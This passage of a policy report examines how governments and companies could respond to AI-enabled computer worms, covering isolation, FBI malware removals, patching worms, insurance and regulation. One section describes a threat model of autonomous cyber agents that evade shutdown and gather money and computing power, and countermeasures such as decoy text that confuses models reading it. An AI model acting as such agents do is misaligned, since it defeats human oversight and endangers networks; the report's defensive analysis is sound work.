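Isolating infected devices is unlikely to stop a worm by itself, but it could work if better device standards had already protected many of them. In the illustrative home-device outbreak, suppose providers isolate some devices two days after infection and miss the rest, which stay infected for 30 days. The outbreak shrinks only if providers isolate about 94 per cent of infected devices. If half the vulnerable devices were already protected, isolating 80 per cent would be enough.

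The main objection to cutting off infected customers is that it can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Some households rely on their connection for emergency calls or medical monitors. If a provider with 10 million customers wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would cut off 10,000 homes. Providers also usually see only one address for the whole household, so they can't tell whether traffic comes from the television box or the baby monitor. They could reduce the harm by blocking only the suspicious kind of traffic at first, always allowing emergency calls, and restoring service on request while they investigate.

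Contracts usually let providers suspend an infected customer, and federal privacy law lets them monitor traffic to protect their own networks. Requiring them to do this is legally harder, because a provider that searches traffic on the government's orders may count as its agent under the Fourth Amendment. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring providers to act on traffic patterns they already see, without opening the contents. It could require large providers to build and test the systems for this now, and to use them only in a declared emergency.

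Japan intervened at an earlier stage. A 2018 law lets a government research institute try common passwords on devices connected to the internet, so that internet providers can warn the owners of devices that accept one. Americans might dislike officials trying to log in to their devices, but the programme finds weak devices before a worm infects them.

### Emergency orders to companies

Electricity is the only sector with a clear American model for emergency orders. Under a 2015 law, the president can declare a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary can then order operators to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The law also gives operators a way to recover their costs. Congress has not given anyone the same power over hospitals or cloud providers. A 1934 law lets the president close or take over wire communications, but only during a war or threat of war, and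 shutting down a network would be a crude way to protect it.

A broader Senate bill in 2010 would have let the president order operators of critical infrastructure to take emergency measures. Opponents called it an internet kill switch, and it never passed. Their concern about its breadth had merit, because a government able to disconnect networks at will could silence critics or accidentally do great damage.

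A much narrower power would address most of these concerns. It could cover only large network operators, cloud companies and hosts of AI models, last 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and allow orders only to block specified malicious traffic or cut off accounts the worm was using. An order to a utility is more dangerous, because officials in Washington do not know which of its controllers maintains pressure. It should specify the required result, such as no outgoing connections from the office network, and let the operator refuse if complying would endanger life.

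A government order would come too late to stop a worm as fast as Slammer. If officials took 12 hours to draft one, a worm like WannaCry would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Orders would help mainly against slower AI worms, especially any that depend on a remote model.

### Deleting a worm by warrant

The FBI's strongest tool is a search warrant that lets it delete malware from computers whose owners may not know they are infected. Before December 2016, a federal judge could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district, so a botnet spread across the country might have required dozens of warrants. Under a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, one judge can now approve remote searches outside the district when technology hides a computer's location, or when an investigation concerns computers that hackers have damaged in five or more districts.

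| Operation | How the FBI reached the malware | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange servers, April 2021 | Sent commands through back doors the attackers had left | Hundreds in the United States |
| Qakbot botnet, August 2023 | Redirected its traffic to FBI servers, which sent an uninstaller | More than 700,000 found infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States |
| PlugX spyware, August 2024 to January 2025 | Triggered the malware's own delete command from its command server | 4,258 in the United States |

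The Qakbot figure counts infections found, so the number cleaned may be lower. PlugX is the closest of the three to a worm, because this version copied itself through USB drives. A French security company had taken over an address that the malware contacted for instructions, and found that the malware would delete itself on command. French police shared the method.

All three operations were slow compared with how fast a worm can spread. Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021, and the FBI obtained its warrant on 9 April. In those 38 days, the illustrative home-device worm would grow more than 6,000-fold. The PlugX operation required nine warrants and took about five months. Prosecutors can shorten the legal work by preparing warrant applications in advance, but engineers still have to test the deletion command on every kind of machine it might reach.

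A single clean-up also buys less time than the numbers suggest. If it removes a share x of infections and leaves the machines vulnerable, it sets a growing worm back by:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − x))

Removing 90 per cent of infections would delay a worm that doubles every three days by only ten days. The FBI therefore also has to block the worm's means of entry, or repeat the clean-up. In the Exchange case, it removed the back doors without patching the servers. In a 2024 operation against routers under Russian control, it also changed the firewall settings to block remote access until the owners restored the original settings.

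#### When there is no command server

Qakbot and PlugX each took commands from a server that investigators could control. The Toronto worm had no such server, and someone who released a similar worm might be unable to control it either. The precedents suggest two other ways government could respond.

In the Exchange operation, the FBI used a back door on each machine. If a worm leaves one, the FBI can use it too, if investigators can work out how. Copies of a worm that doesn't adapt will probably all leave the same back door, but copies of an adaptive worm might leave different ones or none.

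The other option is to join the worm's network. Joanap, a North Korean botnet that spread with the help of a worm, passed instructions directly between infected machines. In an operation announced in January 2019, FBI and Air Force investigators ran computers that posed as infected machines and collected the addresses of the others. This let them identify victims to warn, but it did not clean the machines. Investigators could use a similar method against an AI worm if its weaker machines send queries to infected hosts that run the model. They could map those hosts and ask providers to block them, cutting the weaker machines off from the model.

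If neither approach works, the FBI would have to break into infected machines through the flaws the worm had used. That is a much bigger step than sending a delete command to a program designed to accept one. Investigators could accidentally crash a hospital's equipment, and they would need a different attack for each kind of flaw. A warrant must also describe what the government will search and seize, which is hard when the worm changes between machines. Courts have not settled how much such a warrant could authorize.

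Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups opposed the 2016 change because it let one judge approve the hacking of thousands of computers whose owners were themselves victims. Owners may learn of the search only afterwards, since the rule requires only reasonable efforts to notify them. The Justice Department replied that the change affected only which judge could hear an application and did not alter constitutional limits. The operations have been careful so far, and the best way to keep them careful is to require independent testing of each command, a public count of machines cleaned and damaged, and compensation for owners whose machines the FBI damages.

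### Hitting back, and worms that patch

Companies sometimes ask for the right to counter-attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids them from breaking into other people's computers, and the 2015 information-sharing act protects defensive measures only if they do not harm or break into someone else's systems. A 2017 House bill would have let victims act outside their own networks to identify an attacker and disrupt the attack, after notifying the FBI. Supporters argued, correctly, that the police were too few and too slow, but the bill did not pass.

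Letting companies disable the computers that attack them fails against worms because the attacking machine belongs to another victim. A bank that disabled the computer attacking it might shut down a hospital's scanner and leave the worm's author untouched. Companies already have a safer option. Since 2010, Microsoft has repeatedly persuaded civil courts to give it control of web addresses that botnets use. A judge must review the evidence before issuing such an order, but the order does little against a worm that doesn't need web addresses.

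Someone has already tried the most ambitious form of counter-attack, which is to release a second worm that removes the first. In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began to spread through a Windows flaw, an unknown author released Welchia. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. But it also sent so much traffic in search of new machines that it clogged the networks it was supposed to protect. Welchia infected some cash machines and disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, and in September the State Department's system for screening visa applicants failed for several hours.

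A better-written patching worm could limit its traffic, but it would then spread slowly, and the hostile worm would have a head start. If the patching worm begins on one machine when the hostile worm has 1,000, and both double at the same rate, it will reach roughly one clean machine for every thousand the hostile worm reaches. To do better, it must spread faster or take over infected machines, and both make accidents more likely. It would also enter computers abroad, where an American warrant has no authority. Guan and colleagues suggest turning their worm into a patching tool, which makes sense on a network whose owner has agreed to it, because that consent removes most of these problems.

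### Defenders that act by themselves

Only software that isolates infected machines automatically can respond quickly enough to a worm like WannaCry. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes a national "digital immune system" made of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain anything unusual before people notice. Banks already use similar models to stop fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants federal research money for purpose-built models, shared tests to show that they work, help for small utilities and schools, a role for the people who run the systems, and strong protection for the models themselves.

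The last item in the list deserves more weight than its position suggests. A defensive agent with the power to disconnect machines across a country's hospitals would be a very attractive target. Even without taking it over, an attacker might be able to make it disconnect healthy machines by making them look infected.

An honest mistake can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly forty times as many as the WannaCry worm infected.

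How sure should an agent be before it acts? Let p be the chance that a machine is infected, C the cost of isolating it wrongly and L the loss avoided by isolating it rightly. Isolation is worthwhile when:

p > C / (C + L)

For an office computer, a false alarm might cost $100 and a correct one save $2,600, so the agent should act whenever the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds about 4 per cent. For a water plant's control system, both figures might be $1 million, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. Countershift's advice to decide in advance which responses are automatic follows the same logic. Agents should isolate ordinary computers at once, and staff should be able to undo this within minutes. A person should decide whether to isolate any system that keeps people alive.

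Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told Zurier that nobody can "layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation". He sells an access-control product, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worm experiments support him. An agent can't protect a machine for very long if the administrator password is the factory default.

#### Agents that resist shutdown

Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents would be harder to stop than current worms. The March 2026 report behind Just Security's warning about offensive AI defines them as systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight, while finding their own money and computing power and evading attempts to stop them. None of the AI worms tested in 2026 comes close to this. Extrapolating from the pace of AI progress, the report gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents will become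 feasible, though it calls the extrapolation naive.

The report's countermeasures have four aims: delay the spread of the technology, defend likely targets, detect the agents and disrupt them. Only the last two help once an agent is loose. Besides decoys, the report suggests cutting off an agent's access to computing power and money, and exploiting weaknesses in its AI model. For instance, a defender might leave text on a decoy machine that confuses any model reading it. That would be legal on the defender's own machines and cost almost nothing, though an attacker could train a model to ignore it. The report describes these ideas as illustrative and unvalidated.

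Three of the seven recommendations would directly improve an emergency response. Governments and industry should agree on procedures for incidents involving autonomous systems, fund research on countermeasures that the market neglects, and strengthen controls on access to models, computing power and money. The other four are to track the technology's real-world progress, harden essential services, research ways to keep control of the government's own agents, and set legal limits on their use. Funding for countermeasure research is the most urgent, because countermeasures need to be tested before an outbreak.

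### Paying for recovery

In November 2026 a run of technology failures, one of which grounded flights, gave the country some practice in recovering from outages. Starks (2026) reports in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that Andersen knew of no cyberattack behind the grounding and thought attention to AI-discovered flaws might have overshadowed the need to withstand every kind of failure. He is right that recovery is much the same whatever the cause. A hospital that can work on paper for three days can do so whether a worm or a bad update disabled its computers.

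Under a 2021 law, the homeland security secretary can declare a significant incident and draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private victims, for instance by replacing equipment. Congress provided $100 million over five years. At Lloyd's figure of $2,600 for each infected computer, that would cover about 38,000 computers. No secretary appears to have made a declaration yet. The fund could pay for specialists to help a few dozen hospitals and utilities, which is probably its best use, but it is too small to cover a country's losses from another attack like NotPetya.

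Insurers could carry more of the cost, but a worm can hit all their customers at once. Because of this risk, the Lloyd's market has required stand-alone cyber policies since 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Proving who was behind an attack can take years, and Merck's dispute with its insurers over NotPetya lasted until January 2024.

The government already shares insurers' losses from terrorism, under a programme that expires at the end of 2027. The programme can cover cyberattacks, but only if officials certify them as terrorism, and a criminal's escaped worm would not qualify. GAO recommended in 2022 that CISA and the Treasury study whether catastrophic cyberattacks need a separate federal insurance response.

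A government backstop for insurers should depend on the size of the loss, so that nobody has to identify a worm's author before the government pays. Suppose insurers paid the first $10 billion of insured losses and the government paid 80 per cent of the rest. A worm that caused $40 billion of insured losses would cost taxpayers $24 billion. If such a worm had a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the expected cost would be $240 million a year, which the government could recover by charging insurers a fee.

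Cheap insurance can lead companies to neglect their security, as critics point out, so a backstop should cover only policyholders that keep tested offline backups and meet a few other basic requirements. A backstop can't replace the fund, however, because households and small firms without insurance would get nothing from it.

### Help from other countries

An American clean-up has a limited effect on a worm that has spread worldwide. If a quarter of the infected devices were in the United States and the FBI cleaned every one of them overnight, that would delay the home-device worm by little more than a day, according to the formula above. Infected devices abroad would soon reinfect any American ones that were still vulnerable.

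In its international plan for 2025 and 2026, CISA (2024) prioritized operational work with foreign partners and aimed to reduce risks to the foreign systems that American infrastructure depends on. Other governments have their own reasons to cooperate. Switzerland, for example, confirmed in late November that AI agents had attacked its companies and critical infrastructure, Constantin reports.

The PlugX operation shows how such cooperation can work. The French found the removal method, and each country could use it on computers within its borders under its own law, so no police force had to hack computers abroad. For a fast worm, allies would need to agree beforehand on who tests a removal tool, how they share it securely and which official in each country can approve its use outside working hours.

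China would be harder to work with but might be more useful, since Chinese companies make many of the cheap devices a worm might infect. A manufacturer that still controls its update system could patch all its devices within days, without a warrant or a visit to anyone's home. American officials should find out now which manufacturers can do that and how to reach them.

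## How would these measures affect innovation?

Economists have barely studied how cybersecurity rules affect innovation, so most of the evidence comes from related fields, mainly medical device approval and European privacy law. Rules there harmed innovation most when they raised the price of something that new firms needed, or when firms could not tell what the rules required. Most of the security duties proposed for operators and manufacturers would not create either problem. Limits on security research and vague powers to block AI models pose a greater risk to innovation.

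### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

Firms of every size have to read a rule, take legal advice and set up records. If this work costs $200,000 a year, it takes 10 per cent of revenue at a start-up with sales of $2 million and 0.01 per cent at a company with sales of $2 billion. Some duties cost far less; CISA's estimate for CIRCIA comes to about $400 a year per covered organisation. Staff time may be harder to spare than money. R Street Institute cites estimates that the United States is short of 500,000 to 700,000 cybersecurity workers, so a small firm may be unable to hire a second specialist to do the paperwork while the first patches systems.

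The best-studied example of such costs is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in European and American start-ups before and after that date. An early version estimated that the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American deals, and the average deal size by 39.6 per cent.

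*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and half as many new ones arrived. This design is weaker because app makers everywhere sell to Europeans, which leaves no clean comparison group. Google also raised its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain some of the decline.

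Some of the damage was temporary. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

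These figures probably overstate how much security rules would affect innovation. The GDPR limits the use of personal data, which many online businesses rely on. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent. A ban on shared default passwords would not restrict the use of data. The GDPR does include security duties, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, but none of the four studies separates the cost of these duties from that of the law's other requirements.

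The shift towards large suppliers is the effect most likely to carry over to these measures, since a hospital worried about a new security rule will tend to buy from the company with the largest compliance department. That could speed up patching, but it would also leave more machines with the same weaknesses for a worm to exploit.

### Delay and legal uncertainty

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. They took 7.2 months longer to approve the first device of a new kind than its later rivals, a delay that Stern estimated added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing the first device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the first to market a new kind of device.

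The June 2026 order lets the government have an AI model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, which is about a seventh of that extra wait. But a month matters more in AI. Anthropic released two successive Claude Opus models three months apart, so a developer that waited 30 days after finishing a model could lose a third of the time that model would be its newest.

Stern also found that novelty explained little of the extra wait, and that approval became meaningfully faster once regulators published objective guidelines for a type of device. The June order instead keeps its threshold secret, so developers cannot plan for it.

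*Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) argues that legal uncertainty harms safety as well as business, because companies hesitate to act against a threat when they don't know which rules apply. The paper is a policy brief and gives no data on the size of this effect. It recommends an inexpensive remedy: agencies should state in advance how existing laws apply to AI, as the FCC did when it confirmed that a law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. A 2020 order required agencies to list their powers over AI, but only 12 per cent complied.

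Sudden enforcement also hurts firms that only use a model. Italy's privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline in the country in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They report that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block rose. That loss was small, but Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable for more than two weeks in June 2026. Companies that had built it into their products may have needed longer to adapt than a programmer who could switch tools.

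### Security researchers and volunteer programmers

Security research often looks like crime, so badly drafted rules can stop it. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". In 2015 the United States proposed a rule so broad that Google said it might need thousands of licences to discuss security flaws with its own staff and outside researchers. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal risk. The member countries did not exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response until December 2017.

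Fear of lawsuits also discourages security research. In a 2016 survey of about 400 researchers, organised through the Commerce Department's NTIA, 60 per cent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a rough guide. The legal risk has since fallen. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith research under it. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

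AI research has less protection than ordinary security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that developers' terms of service often forbid the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, so researchers risk losing their accounts. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI models from the ban on bypassing technical locks, although it already exempted ordinary security research.

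Congress could write the Justice Department's policy into law and extend it to civil suits and AI models. Researchers would be protected if they tested in a way designed to avoid harm, reported what they found to someone who could fix it, and did not demand payment for their silence. Tests of self-spreading code should also have to run on a sealed network whose owner has agreed to the test. The Toronto team's experiment met this condition, but a plain ban on creating AI worms would have outlawed it without deterring criminals.

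Some evidence suggests that legal assurance encourages security researchers to report flaws. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. By the end of 2022 its reporting platform had received more than 1,300 valid reports, though it is not known how many researchers would have submitted without the order. Agencies had fixed about 84 per cent of the reported flaws.

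Volunteers who write open-source software earn nothing from it, so even a small legal duty may lead them to stop. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion to replace the open-source code they use, and that 5 per cent of developers produced 96 per cent of that value. A rule that drove away a few thousand of those developers could therefore do great damage.

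The closest evidence on liability comes from medical implants. Around 1990, patients harmed by a jaw implant sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each one. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. In *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices. Volunteers who write software are in much the same position as DuPont was, because they earn little from the product but could take a large share of the blame. This is a strong reason to exempt them from liability.

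Open-source groups protested that the European Union's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act could treat volunteers as manufacturers. The final law exempts code supplied outside commercial activity, and it gives the foundations that support major projects lighter duties and no fines.

### Would the work move abroad?

The strongest American precedent is the control of encryption in the 1990s, when companies needed a licence to export software with strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. The controls were not keeping encryption out of foreign hands, though the count doesn't prove that they caused the growth. The government relaxed them in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could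 still force many browsers and websites to use the weak encryption that vendors had once added for export.

Rules on products sold in the United States give companies less reason to leave, because foreign makers have to meet them too. A firm may still keep a product out of the market. Meta, for example, launched its social network Threads in July 2023 but held it back from the EU until December, citing regulatory uncertainty. By contrast, a rule that applies only to models trained in the United States would give developers a direct reason to train elsewhere. Wherever possible, duties on AI developers should therefore depend on where the product is sold. The main exception is the containment of dangerous tests, which has to apply where the test happens.

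### What insecurity costs innovators

People avoid services they don't trust. When the Census Bureau surveyed 41,000 households for NTIA in July 2015, 45 per cent of those online said that privacy or security worries had kept them from banking, shopping, posting or similar activities in the previous year. Respondents may have overstated how much these worries changed what they did. General distrust hurts a start-up more than a famous bank, because customers have only their general trust in such services as a reason to believe a start-up's promises.

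Health records offer a better test of whether rules create trust. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) compared US states and found that strict privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. The laws made it harder to exchange records, which was a large part of the reason to adopt electronic ones. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid et al., 2016) studied the exchanges through which hospitals share these records. It found that privacy rules alone held the exchanges back, but that among states offering incentives to build them, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges.

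The second result supports the claim that clear rules can help create a market, at least when public money comes with them. The first is a reason not to assume that every protective rule will do so. Most of the basic security measures in this report are closer to the second case, because patching and backups don't stop anyone from exchanging data. Network segmentation can block those exchanges if a hospital carries it too far.

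### One federal rule or many state ones

A company that sells software nationally may have to comply with a separate law in every state that passes one. Congress can prevent this through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly since 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
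| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in a House budget bill | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Pre-emption in the annual defence bill | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money | States kept legislating |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft overriding state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
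| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state AI laws as overridden by federal rules | The commission asked for public comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, overriding three kinds of state duty on AI developers | House leaders sent it to committee |

No federal statute pre-empted state AI laws in early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, arguing that neither the president nor the trade commission can override state law without Congress. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

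Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. In November, Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Republican Jay Obernolte, called for "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is possible. President Trump could veto such a standard, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation.

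#### The case for each side

Obernolte argues that one national standard would give developers clear rules. Technology companies have pressed Congress for one since at least 2025, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. EFF, a digital rights group, opposed the original ten-year ban because states had responded faster than Congress to emerging harms. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Both camps are well funded, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes estimate of $150 million for the lobbying fight.

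Bullock (2026) argues for federal action in *Congress Should Do Something*. Illinois requires audits of AI developers but lets each developer hire and pay its own auditor, and its law gives no agency express power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. California's law lets a company comply with a very general safety plan, as xAI does. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both audits and safety plans. Bullock nevertheless opposed the June draft because it might override many unrelated state laws. He preferred "one-to-one" pre-emption, in which a federal duty replaces only the matching state duty.

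The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. It would pre-empt state rules only on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws on matters such as data breaches. The difference matters for worms because the June draft, which covered evaluation before release, would probably have pre-empted a state law requiring developers to seal off their hacking tests. Such a law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because the Act does not mention containment.

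The bill might also improve reporting. According to the summary, a developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if it caused no death or injury, whereas California's law requires a report only when it does. Under the bill, the summer's break-ins might have had to be reported.

Bullock notes that New York and Illinois largely copied California's transparency rules, so a developer that complies with one state's rules has already done most of the work of complying with the others. The current burden of the state patchwork is therefore easy to overstate, but it would grow if more states wrote different rules.

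Differences between state laws can also produce evidence of a policy's effects. California's law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. A single federal law in 2003 would have spared companies dozens of different definitions, but its effect would have been harder to measure.

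Floor pre-emption keeps that advantage, though it gives companies less of the certainty they want. Someone would have to decide whether a state's requirement for a brief notice within 24 hours is more protective than a full federal report after 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the law. If states accepted the federal report in place of their own, they could still add duties that the federal law lacks, such as containment.

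### Designs that lower the cost

The FRONTIER Act tries to protect small firms by exempting them from its stricter requirements. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information and report serious incidents. Only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Those with at least $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending must also undergo continuous outside assessment.

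Exempting smaller firms from regulation can also discourage innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they reach 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The study estimated that this reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5 per cent. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that compliance took the largest share of the wage bill at workplaces of about 500 people, which were too big for many exemptions and too small to spread the cost.

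Several small steps are therefore better than one large one. Size is also an incomplete measure of the danger from worms, since a small supplier can infect every utility it serves. The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because the summary mentions a power for officials to raise its thresholds but none to lower them to cover smaller models.

Sensible limits on which firms the rules cover help innovation as much as an exemption does. Mittelsteadt points out that more than half of the American economy, including casinos and zoos, counts as critical infrastructure. Congress could spare many firms the costlier duties by applying them only to operators whose failure would quickly endanger people or shut down other services.

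Safe harbours offer legal protection to firms that adopt security measures, without requiring them to do so. Since September 2025, Texas has shielded businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach if they had a suitable security programme. The smallest need little more than password rules and staff training, while larger ones must follow recognised standards. Firms may choose defences for the legal protection rather than for security. Many breach laws excuse companies that encrypt their data, but Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised losses among hospitals that used encryption, and a rise in losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. A safe harbour should therefore require several working defences, such as a backup that staff have restored in a test.

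Performance goals let a firm choose the cheapest way to reach a required result, but they work only if someone can check the result. New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with broad goals in the early 1990s. Builders then put up thousands of houses that leaked, and the leaks took years to show. Performance goals for security have the same weakness when an attack is the first real test. They suit network segmentation, which an inspector can test. For default passwords, a prescribed method is easier for small firms to follow than a goal they must interpret.

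Emergency powers should have expiry dates to limit the harm from a mistaken order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order restricting a dangerous model would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding. But an expiry date on a legal protection, such as the one in the 2015 information-sharing act, can discourage companies from relying on it. Congress could require a review of such laws every few years while keeping them in force.

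Public funding is the most direct way to help operators that can't pay for security. When the FCC offered schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity in a three-year pilot, 2,734 applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times what was available. Some probably asked for more than they needed, but the response suggests that many small organisations neglect security because they lack money.

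Grants can be slow. Congress created a four-year, $1 billion programme for state and local governments in 2021, and GAO found that by August 2024 officials had provided about $172 million for 839 projects. To receive a grant, a town may have to write a security plan, find matching funds and wait for its state to pass the money on. It may benefit more from a ready-to-use service, such as shared monitoring or backups that a federal agency buys in bulk.
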